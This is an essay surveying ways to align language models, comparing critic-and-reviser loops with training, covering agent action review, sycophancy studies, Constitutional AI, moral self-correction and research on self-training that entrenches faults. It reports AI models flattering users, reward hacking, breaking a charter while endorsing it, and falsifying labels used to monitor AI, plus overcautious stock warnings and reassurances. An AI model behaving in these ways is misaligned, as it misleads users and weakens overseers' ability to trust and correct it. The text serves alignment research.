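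A company that keeps its weights private can make the loop compulsory, but more ordinary failures are still possible. An engineer might add a second route to the model that bypasses the critic, or the critic might time out. The company has to decide in advance whether the system should respond to a timeout by sending the unreviewed draft or sending nothing. Sending nothing is probably right for a medical service, but it means that users get no answer whenever the critic fails.

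### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

Developers can't demonstrate every situation, so training has to carry over to new ones. It did in *Alignment Pretraining*, where training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. Training on Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents also increased the model's compassion towards people, though the documents never mentioned them.

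Exact rules carried over less well. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, although the midtraining documents covered them. GLM-4.5-Air complied with those two clauses 53% of the time after charter midtraining, compared with 19% after training on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. In a second experiment, which used an invented programming language, compliance with the rules left out of the fine-tuning examples fell as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

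A revision loop can put a rule in the critic's prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember it from training. This helps when the rule is known and only the case is new, but the critic may not notice that the rule applies in an unfamiliar subject. Pan and colleagues rate methods that correct outputs as able to generalise, but warn that training-free methods in general can't learn from large alignment datasets and may fail on harder cases. For example, URIAL, which uses three worked examples, gave unsafe answers to a third of the attacks in their test.

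None of these studies compared languages. A model that is poor at Yoruba will probably write a weak draft, critique and rewrite, and a reward model trained mostly on English may not pick the best answer. A critic that is better at Yoruba, or one that works from a good translation, would help more than further rounds of revision. More Yoruba training data could improve every step.

### Actions that cannot be undone

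In a chat, a draft has no effect until somebody reads it, but when an agent writes a command to send an email, transfer money or delete a folder, the software normally carries it out at once. A critic that reads the agent's report an hour later can improve the report, but the email has already been sent.

Review therefore has to come between the command and its execution. The software holds the proposed command as a draft while the critic either approves it or writes an instruction for changing it. The critic needs context as well as the text of the command. For a command that deletes a folder, that context includes what the folder contains and whether a backup exists. The critic also needs the history of the task, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

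Having a critic review every action soon becomes impractical. An agent that takes 200 actions spends nearly 17 minutes waiting if each review takes five seconds. If the critic wrongly objects to 1% of harmless actions, 87% of such runs will have at least one false alarm. If only five of the actions are irreversible and the critic reviews only those, the wait falls to 25 seconds and the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but someone has to classify the actions correctly first. Developers can also make fewer actions irreversible, for instance by having the agent save emails as drafts instead of sending them, or move files to a folder they can be recovered from instead of deleting them.

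The reviewing model can fail too. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies of misconduct by frontier models from several developers, one of which involved falsifying labels used to monitor AI. A fixed limit in the software or a person's approval is a safer last check on a large payment than another model's review.

Training has the advantage of changing which action the agent proposes. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. In tests that gave agents an opportunity for misconduct, these models did better than models that were only fine-tuned, at every amount of data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. However, OpenAI's study found no clear improvement on more realistic agent tests.

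Developers can't check such training by interviewing the model. After training on data with 2% conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it mostly chose the cheapest crew. Testing an agent requires letting it act in an environment where its mistakes do no lasting damage.

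## Whether the answer changes or the model's tendencies change

Revising a model's answer changes the system's output but not the model's disposition. An output is a text or action that the whole system produces. A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations when no revision loop is running, measured by rates such as how often it flatters or refuses over many prompts and repeated samples. For example, a critic that stops a bad payment changes what happens to the money but not what the agent will propose next time.

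With a loop in place, the probability of a final answer $y_1$ is

$$\pi_{\text{loop}}(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\,c} \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\;\kappa(c \mid x, y_0)\;\rho(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)$$

where $\kappa$ is the probability that the critic writes instruction $c$ about draft $y_0$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the reviser turns them into $y_1$. A developer improves the result by choosing a better critic or reviser. The first factor, the drafting model's own distribution, stays as it was, so revision can't change the drafting model's disposition.

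Training changes $\pi_\theta$, but perhaps only its behavior on prompts like those in the training data. Two open questions are how far the effects of training extend beyond those prompts and how much it matters that revision leaves the model unchanged.

### A flatterer with an editor

Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and one of them describes a plan to open a bakery in a village that already has three, adding that it is bound to succeed. The chatbot's draft answer calls the plan inspired. A critic writes an instruction to drop the praise, point out the three competitors and ask for a sales estimate. The revised answer does all of this, and the user gets useful advice. Four tests can show whether anything besides the answer has changed.

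With the loop switched off, the same model given the same request calls the bakery inspired again. But if the revised answers stay in the conversation, the model may flatter less for a while, because it reads its own candid replies before writing the next draft. A new conversation removes that effect, whereas a model successfully trained against flattery would still be candid.

If the task changes to marking the user's business plan out of ten, a critic whose prompt is about praise may well pass an inflated 9, since a number contains no flattering words. Training can fail here too, if the model learned to leave out compliments but still inflates marks.

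The model's hidden reasoning may contain a remark that the user is obviously proud of the plan, followed by a search for reasons to agree. An editor who sees only the answer can remove the agreement without learning where it came from.

A model that can search the web and sign documents might look up successful village bakeries, skip the failures, and then sign a bakery lease. A critic that edits the final report can make its tone sober, but the model has already gathered one-sided evidence and signed the lease.

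Trained models need the last test as much as models whose answers are revised. In the trading-voyage experiment described earlier, a model kept endorsing its charter in conversation but mostly broke the charter's rules in practice.

### Flattery in the reasoning

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the third test in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. They asked six models questions with and without a hint, which came either from the user ("I think the answer might be...") or from a Stanford professor. When a question had a right answer, the hint was always wrong. Each model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how often four of the models switched from a right answer without the hint to the suggested answer with it.

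| Model | User's hint, direct answer | User's hint, with reasoning | Professor's hint, direct answer | Professor's hint, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced this kind of flattery in most models but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a model still gave in, its reasoning often contained contradictions, wrong calculations or invented facts that led to the suggested answer. On questions of opinion, the reasoning tended to give only one side. Its length, sentence structure and tone hardly differed from those of reasoning without a hint, so a critic would have to check the argument itself to notice the flattery.

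Feng and colleagues also measured which answer three open models favoured internally. The models leaned clearly towards the suggested answer before the first word of output, and this lean shifted as the reasoning went on.

The experiment used older models and concerned reasoning before an answer, with no revision afterwards. Even so, it suggests that a flattering draft may include a respectable-looking argument, and that a critic that targets only the praise could leave the argument in place. Clean reasoning also doesn't prove that a model has stopped flattering, because the reasoning it writes down may not match the computation behind its answer.

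### The argument that alignment is superficial

If training changes only the surface of a model's behaviour, leaving the weights alone gives up very little. The LIMA paper proposed this idea in 2023 as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format and style to use with users. LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, gave answers that people often liked as much as those of models with far more alignment training. Later that year the URIAL paper compared base models with their aligned versions and found that they mostly favoured the same next token. The differences were largely in stylistic words, such as those that open an answer or add a disclaimer. This fits the result described earlier, that URIAL's three worked examples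 did about as well as fine-tuning.

The hypothesis adds a first premise and a stronger conclusion to the earlier argument that revision can match preference training:

1. A model learns almost everything it knows and can do in pre-training.
2. Alignment training mostly selects one way of answering from those the model already has.
3. An instruction about each answer can make the same selection.
4. So editing answers achieves what alignment training achieves, and editing is enough.

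The first premise is roughly right for ordinary preference training. LIMA and URIAL are both imperfect evidence for editing finished answers. LIMA changed the weights, so it shows that a little training can have a large effect. URIAL changed no weights, but its examples come before the answer.

The second premise conflates the size of a change with its importance. Two models can agree on nearly every token and still differ on whether to begin the response to a dangerous request with "Sure" or "Sorry". The answers a model can already give also include opposite opinions on abortion as well as different tones, so choosing among them is more than a matter of style.

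As described earlier, the third premise is weak for small models. Another weakness is that an instruction selects a way of answering only where the loop runs, whereas training stores that selection in the weights, so it also affects tool calls, hidden reasoning and every copy of the model.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that editing answers is as good as training the model. If training is superficial, the two could be equally inadequate, because both would leave the model's underlying tendencies unchanged. The conclusion that editing is enough also requires the premise that the model's outward behavior is what matters, which is a claim about what people need from the model.

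### What post-training does to a model's opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on the second premise in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies during training. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, on eleven topics such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer took a supporting, opposing or neutral stance on the topic. The drift is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus the average at the start.

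Supervised fine-tuning moved these stances early and sometimes a long way. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. The change was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Among the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, so each shift was toward the dataset's majority stance. People chose both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the model's stances.

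Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with preference optimisation on two standard datasets. Most further shifts were small, but support on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both increases are bigger than the Alpaca effect on immigration, so their report of "minimal to no" further drift is a little too strong.

The researchers think the shifts were generally small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets take much the same stance and differ mainly in wording, tone and length. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With the supportive answers marked as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. DPO moved the model only part of the way toward the preferred stance when that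 stance opposed the one it had picked up in fine-tuning.

So preference training is often superficial, but much of that comes from the data. In the earlier comparison by Li and colleagues, TPO matched or beat DPO, but both answers in each DPO pair came from the same model, so the pairs probably contained little disagreement about values either. The comparison therefore doesn't show that revision could match training designed to change a model's opinions.

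Bhatia and colleagues tested models without a revision loop, so their results describe the models' own tendencies, but only as they appear in answers to questions. The models could show different tendencies when acting as agents.

### How many values yield to a prompt

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey of models' values. They put about 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, combining 242 questions from the World Values Survey with 625 descriptions of a situation. They then converted the replies into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition, security and benevolence. Using so many queries makes sense because a single reply is a poor guide to a model's disposition. On one subjective task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions across five runs.

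The paper also ranks four ways of shifting a model's value by the resources they require, from least to most: prompting, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning (SFT or DPO), and continued pre-training. A method counts as effective if it shifts the score by at least a threshold based on typical differences between countries. The ranking covers only two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, for a total of 20 combinations of model and value. Zhang and colleagues then checked their labels on a second dataset.

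| Label | Combinations | Confirmed on the second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 13 | 12 of 12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| SFT or DPO | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Continued pre-training | 1 | 1 of 1 |

The columns don't quite match because the check lists Llama's score for stimulation, the taste for novelty, under fine-tuning instead of prompts.

A prompt was enough for about two thirds of the combinations, and the true share may be higher because the paper classes a value under fine-tuning when training moved it much further than a prompt did, even if the prompt had a sizeable effect. Qwen's stimulation score is in the fine-tuning class although a prompt moved it by 0.50, nearly twice as much as a prompt moved its conformity score, which is in the prompt class. On the second dataset, prompts were enough for four of the five combinations classed under fine-tuning. In the paper's showcase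 example, a prompt raises Qwen's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, but the paper's table lists that value as needing training.

The last row provides almost no evidence. It contains one value, Qwen's respect for tradition, which got its label by default because no less intensive method changed it enough. The published tables contain no result for continued pre-training, so it is unknown whether that would have worked.

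The study scored the model while the prompt was in place, so "yields to a prompt" means that the output changed. The weights stayed the same, and the value would presumably return to its old level without the prompt. The result is encouraging for revising outputs, since a generated instruction also works through the context. But a reviser starts from a finished draft, and models tend to stay close to an earlier attempt, so an instruction given after the draft may change a value less. It may also change it more, because it can name the offending sentence. The study doesn't show which, because all its prompts came before the answer.

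Two other studies support the view that prompts can strongly affect a model's outputs, though they too gave the prompt before the model answered. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with direct edits to a model's internal activations as ways of changing personality, sentiment and style. On a scale from 0 to 4 that combines the intended change with fluency and relevance, prompts scored about 3.1 with Gemma-2-9B and the best activation method scored 2.56. Prompts did about as well when the target was as narrow as using one particular word, while two of the three activation methods scored below 0.1.

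*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) comes closer to a generated instruction. For each request for advice, its system identifies which of 19 values are at stake and prompts the model with the two that matter most to that user. However, it tailors the prompt to the request, without using a draft answer. Prompting with two values worked better than giving the model the user's full profile, but adding small sets of trained weights, one for each value, worked best. Self-enhancement values, which include power and achievement, were the hardest to bring out.

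### Values from training and values from a prompt

A model may write the same sentence whether it acts on a value because of its training or because of a prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same thing happens inside the network in both cases. They collected answers to about 26,000 real user queries, once without a system prompt and once with a prompt telling the model to prioritise a given value. For each condition, they averaged the internal activations over the answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average over the answers that didn't. This gives two directions for each value, an intrinsic one $v_{\text{int}}$ and a prompted one $v_{\text{pr}}$.

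The two directions partly coincide. To see what was left without the overlap, Han and colleagues subtracted from each direction its projection on the other:

$$v_{\text{int}}^{\perp} = v_{\text{int}} - \frac{\langle v_{\text{int}}, v_{\text{pr}} \rangle}{\langle v_{\text{pr}}, v_{\text{pr}} \rangle}\, v_{\text{pr}}$$

They then added each direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it answered an English values questionnaire on a six-point scale. The intrinsic direction raised scores by 1.86 points on average, but by only 0.23 after the overlap was removed. The prompted direction raised them by 2.44 points, and by 1.31 without the overlap. In free-form answers the two directions were more alike, each keeping about half of its effect without the overlap.

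A prompted value uses some of the same internal features as a trained one, so it is more than play-acting. But prompting also seems to add a general push towards doing what the prompt asks, because the difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values. When Han and colleagues strengthened that push on its own, models followed unrelated instructions better, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation. They also became much more likely to obey harmful system prompts. The intrinsic direction produced more varied wording, and the neurons specific to it responded to situations that tend to involve the value, such as effort and setbacks for achievement. Neurons specific to prompting responded more to the value's name and its stock vocabulary.

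For the bakery chatbot, this suggests that an instruction to be candid would work partly through whatever candour the model already has and partly through obedience. Obedience wouldn't keep the model candid if the next instruction were to be encouraging. However, the experiment used system prompts, and nobody has compared these directions with those behind an answer that a model rewrote in response to criticism. The overlap probably exists there too, since the reviser is also following an instruction in its context, but its size is unknown.

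### What moral self-correction changes inside a model

Most of the evidence about what happens inside a model during revision concerns "moral self-correction", in which a model revises its answers to make them less biased or toxic. Much of it comes from one team's experiments on models of around 7 billion parameters, published with Guangliang Liu as first author.

In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B general instructions, such as to avoid stereotypes, over several rounds. Its answers improved. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text and used it to score the model's internal states from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The score was about 1.03 without the instructions and 0.98 at best with them. In one test on bias, they put the correct answer in the instruction. The model's accuracy rose from 63% to 100%,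 but its internal states still showed bias on a similar measure.

In case studies by Liu and colleagues, the model tended to revise its answers by adding harmless text and keeping the toxic phrase. The revisions followed this pattern in 87% of 300 sampled prompts. One draft reported that a footballer had been suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards". The next version kept the phrase and added that many people had found the remark insensitive. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-correction is superficial because it makes the text acceptable without removing what is wrong.

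There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The footballer sentence reports an insult rather than making one, and adding text around the same phrase can improve the toxicity score without improving the answer. The internal measure can also be interpreted in more than one way. A model needs some representation of a stereotype to avoid it, so a trace of the stereotype in its internal states doesn't show that the model tends to act on it. Instructions also don't change the weights, so they couldn't have removed anything stored there.

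A second study comes closer to the test of switching the loop off. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that repeated moral instructions brought a model's outputs to a stable, less toxic level, after about six rounds on average when it was rewriting toxic text. They then inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each time, the internal measure of toxicity jumped at once, so the earlier moral rounds had built up no resistance. Inserting an immoral instruction is a harsher test than switching the loop off, and a model with moral training might also have given way, but the experiment didn't include one.

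In this setup, the model received the first instruction with the question and later instructions after it had drafted an answer. On multiple-choice questions about bias, the whole gain came in the first round, so it came from prompting before the answer rather than from revision. The detoxification task is better evidence about revision because scores kept improving for several rounds.

*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing generated instructions. A DeepSeek model wrote feedback on Mistral 7B's answers without giving the correct answer. On questions that invite stereotypes about age, Mistral chose the unbiased answer 58.6% of the time at first, 87.0% after general instructions and 98.8% after the written feedback. On a separate writing task, average toxicity fell from 0.053 to 0.043 after general instructions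 and to 0.022 after feedback.

The team then showed the model two of its own answers from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. Its choices were correct less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. In tests on six kinds of social bias, self-correction made the model worse at identifying the stereotyped group for four of them. The feedback improved the answers without teaching the model to recognize the problem. Some of this may be noise, since toxicity was initially so low that many pairs of answers must have been hard to tell apart.

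Training a model to correct itself doesn't automatically close this gap. Liu, Qi and colleagues (*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, 2025) examined data for fine-tuning models in moral self-correction and found that this correction relies on shortcuts in how the text is constructed. When they tried to improve correction and diagnosis together, those shortcuts led to inconsistent results.

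A model that fails to correct an answer may still be able to recognise the fault. Tsui found an internal direction that tracks whether a text belongs to the user's turn or the model's own, regardless of the text's subject. Shifting a model's activations along this direction made the model correct more of its own errors. Larger shifts had larger effects, while random shifts did little. So for errors in mathematics, logic and facts, the model already had part of the ability to correct itself. This hasn't been tested for moral faults.

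### Users meet only outputs

One could object that users see only the final answer, so they don't need to know what the internal studies found. The person with the bakery plan needs sound advice, whether or not the first draft was flattering. For a service that translates letters or summarises reports and passes every text through the critic, the quality of the final text is almost all that matters.

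The reply is right for those services, and how far it extends depends on how much of the model's work goes through the loop. Suppose the chatbot flatters in 40% of its drafts. Revision cuts this to 4%, and training would cut it to 10% everywhere. If a share $u$ of the model's work bypasses the loop, the overall rate with revision is

$$4\%\,(1-u) + 40\%\,u$$

This equals 10% when $u$ is one sixth. When $u$ is smaller, the edited flatterer does better than the trained model, even though the flatterer's disposition is four times as bad.

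In a plain chatbot, $u$ can be close to zero. But an agent may make dozens of searches and tool calls for every message a person reads, so if the loop covers only the messages, $u$ is close to one. Tool calls are outputs too, so a developer can have the critic review them, though this adds the delay and false alarms described earlier. Hidden reasoning is harder to include, because an edit to the final answer comes after the reasoning has influenced the model's choices.

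The calculation also treats every lapse as equal. A compliment in an unreviewed message does little harm compared with an unreviewed signature on a lease, so a developer should weight the cases by how much harm they could do. Dispositions also matter when the developer can't list the cases in advance. A low rate of flattery across many kinds of task without the loop is some evidence of how the model will behave on a new task, while a low rate with the loop on is evidence only about situations where the critic can detect flattery. Developers who want both the quality of the edited answers and a better disposition can try training the model on those answers.

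## Training on revised answers

A developer who runs a revision loop collects training data as a by-product, because every request now has a revised answer to go with it. Fine-tuning the model on these pairs teaches it to give the revised answer at once. With $\pi_{\text{loop}}$ as the distribution of the loop's final answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1 \sim \pi_{\text{loop}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\right]$$

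The loss is smallest when $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ equals $\pi_{\text{loop}}(y \mid x)$ for every request. The model has to produce the improved answer without a draft or an instruction in its context. It also learns the loop's mistakes, since training uses the same loss for answers that revision improved and answers that it made worse.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known example is Anthropic's method from 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels saying which answers were harmful. They started from a model with training in helpfulness only, which would assist with almost anything, and proceeded as follows:

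1. The helpful model drafts an answer to a request that someone designed to provoke a harmful one. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, the draft recommended an app for the purpose.
2. The software picks one of 16 written principles at random, and the model critiques its draft under that principle. In the wifi case, it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
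3. The model rewrites the answer. The new version advised against the hack and mentioned the legal risk. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, with a fresh draw of the principle each time.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model on the requests and the revisions from all four rounds, without the drafts or critiques. Bai and colleagues added ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative request, and a language model chooses between them under a principle. These choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

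People had written 42,496 of the provocative requests and a model wrote another 140,335, so four rounds produced about 731,000 revised answers.

A reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers as more harmless but less helpful after each revision. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the model fine-tuned on the revisions was more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than one trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, and less helpful than either. After the final training stage, it was more harmless than both. That comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human preference data had probably rewarded evasion.

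The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asked how to shoplift, and the model suggested food banks instead in its first revision. In the fourth critique, the model objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned children, and it dropped the point about the law in the next revision. Large models did about as well when asked to revise an answer without critiquing it first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

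Too much reinforcement learning made the model harsh with some users, or made it add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help and required no new human labels.

### Using the draft as well

Constitutional AI's fine-tuning stage discards the drafts, but a draft and its revision can also be used as a preference pair. Ji and colleagues tried this with Aligner, a corrector they trained. Aligner corrects the model's answers, and RLHF or DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrections to its own drafts. The next round starts from the newly trained model.

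Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2-7B on Aligner's corrections for three rounds and compared the results with three rounds of ordinary RLHF and DPO. Training on the corrections improved safety and helpfulness in every round, while the ordinary rounds improved helpfulness but left the answers unsafe. They argue that a fixed preference dataset resembles the model's answers less and less as training changes the model, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from, whereas corrections of the model's latest answers stay close to what it currently writes.

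This result comes from one small, old model. The method also assumes that the correction is always the better answer. The earlier tests of Aligner showed that some corrections make an answer less helpful, and each of those produces a training pair with the labels reversed.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* deals with that problem by scoring the revisions. The model drafts an answer $y_0$, receives a critique and writes a revision $y_1$. Training then changes the weights in the direction

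$$\left(R(x, y_1) - \bar{R}_0\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the drafts. A revision that beats the average draft becomes more likely as a first answer, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

The choice of $\bar{R}_0$ matters because the usual practice is to subtract the average reward of the revisions. The model would then get no training signal from a group of equally good revisions, however bad the drafts were. If each of eight revisions has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right 66% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. On puzzles, competition maths and creative writing, the paper's method gave better first answers than GRPO, which trains on rewards alone. The paper includes no safety tests of the method.

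*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses feedback to update the model's weights without generating a revised answer. According to *MulFeRL* (2026), a copy of the model is given the feedback and recomputes the probabilities for each token in the draft. Training then moves the original model, which does not have the feedback, towards those probabilities.

### When training strengthens a fault

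All these methods rely on the revised answers being better in the respects that matter. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the model that writes the training answers already has a fault. They use "consistency training" to mean methods that train a model to agree with its own outputs.

Each experiment had three phases. The first phase fine-tuned a model to give it a known fault. In the second, the faulty model answered new prompts, and one of seven methods turned its answers into training targets. The third phase fine-tuned the faulty model on those targets and measured the fault again. The 602 runs covered four faults and seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

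The faults were sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem), reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour caused by training on risky financial advice) and a spurious correlation (rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance).

In the method closest to a revision loop, the model wrote a draft, then received a stock request to review it carefully and provide an improved version. The table compares training on these refined answers with training on the model's unrefined answers, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. Changes are in percentage points.

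| Fault | Average rate before | Refined answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −11.6 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +0.1 | +1.2 |

Training on refined answers reduced two faults and increased sycophancy. The individual figures are noisy, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points for sycophancy, and the difference between refined and plain answers was not statistically significant. The pattern across all seven methods is much more reliable, since sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, far fewer than expected by chance.

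Whether a fault grew depended on the model's size and earlier training as well as on the fault. Averaged over the five methods that generate training answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version with instruction and preference training. In 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Each combination of model and method had only one run at this size.

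Africa and Mani suggest that training strengthens faults that take a stable form and weakens those that vary from answer to answer. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. Training answers from an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Larger models may hack more coherently, which would explain the reversal at 70B, but nobody has tested this directly.

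Using an independent reward model to pick the best of several answers for training did not solve the problem. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points. Reading the training answers might not reveal the danger either. The data that first made these models sycophantic consisted of about 20 maths examples in which the user was right and the model correctly agreed, but training on them taught the models to agree with users who were wrong.

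Results also worsened on StrongREJECT, a general safety test where a higher score means more useful help with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113. Part of that rise could reflect more coherent answers, since a model that writes nonsense also scores near zero.

The experiment is more a warning about self-training than a test of revision by instruction. Africa and Mani deliberately gave the model its faults, and the stock request didn't require it to write down what was wrong with its draft. Constitutional AI also started from a model with a serious fault, and it reduced that model's willingness to assist with harm. That model had principles instructing it to look for harm, whereas a sycophantic model asked for "an improved version" has to decide for itself what counts as an improvement. A critic explicitly told to look for flattery might do better. Africa and Mani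 advise treating stable faults such as sycophancy before this kind of training and testing for them again afterwards.

### Training a model for the procedure around it

The approaches so far train a model to answer well without the revision loop. A developer who plans to keep using a procedure at inference can instead train the model to work well with it. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *InfAlign* that standard RLHF optimises a single answer from the model, even when the system will generate several and return the best.

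Suppose one model's answers always score 6 points. Another model scores 10 points on 30% of its answers and 3 on the rest, for an average of 5.1. Standard training favours the first model. But if the system returns the best of four answers, the second model averages 8.3 points, while the first still gets 6.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any such procedure, some transformed reward exists that makes ordinary RLHF aim at the right target. Their practical method has three steps:

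1. Replace each answer's reward with its rank $u$, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that it beats. They estimate this from 100 sampled answers.
2. Transform the rank to suit the procedure. For best-of-four, $e^{10u}$ works well.
3. Run reinforcement learning on the transformed reward.

Under this transformation, moving an answer from rank 0.9 to 1.0 increases the reward about 55 times as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6. A middling answer is rarely the best of four, so improving it helps the user little. To protect against an attacker who tries repeatedly and keeps the worst answer, the transformation is $-e^{-10u}$, which concentrates training on the lowest-ranked answers.

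With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, best-of-four win rates were up to 3% higher than the best earlier method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The gain against the repeated attacker was up to 5%. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 model, which agrees with human preferences about 77% of the time.

Balashankar and colleagues showed these gains only for procedures that choose among finished answers by rank, not for revision by instruction. Their general formula does indicate what the reward would be for a loop with a fixed critic and reviser:

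$$\mathcal{R}(x, y_0) = \sum_{c,\,y_1} \kappa(c \mid x, y_0)\,\rho(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)\; C(x, y_1)$$

Here $C(x, y_1)$ is the share of the starting model's revised answers that $y_1$ beats. A draft earns the average score of the revisions it leads to. A model trained this way might write drafts that are easy to improve but poor as they stand, which would be a problem whenever the loop failed to run. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* similarly found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the answer after feedback but hardly improved the first one.

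### What changes when a revision moves into the weights

The most obvious benefit of training on revised answers is lower cost. Once the model gives the revised answer first, nobody has to pay or wait for a critique and a rewrite, so a busy service soon saves more than the training cost. Such a service also gathers training data quickly. At a million answers a day, a revision loop would take under 18 hours to produce as many revisions as Constitutional AI used. If the training generalizes, it may also improve tool calls and other work that the loop never covered.

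The developer may still want to keep the loop as a check, but should measure its repair and harm rates again, because training on the loop's output could make the model accurate enough that further revision does more harm than good.

A developer who trains on revised answers loses the readable record that a revision loop can keep. The loop can store the draft, critique and revision for every answer, so someone investigating a complaint can see what changed and the reason given in the critique. After training, the stored critiques cover only the training examples and don't show why the model answered a new customer as it did. The value of the record depends on the quality of the critiques. In Constitutional AI, revisions often improved the answer even when the critique was wrong, so the stated reason for a change isn't always the real one.

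Training also makes a change harder to undo. Suppose a company's critic adds a warning to every answer about investments, and the company later decides the warning is unnecessary. If the critic revises each answer in a loop, the company can delete one line from the critic's prompt, and the warnings stop with the next answer. A model trained on the revised answers will keep writing them. The company can go back to the old weights, but it loses everything else the model has learned since. It can also train the model again on answers without the warning, or have a critic remove the warning each time, which brings back the computation that training was meant to save. If the change is in a separate LoRA, the company can detach it. But if it has already published the weights, other people will keep running the version with the warnings.
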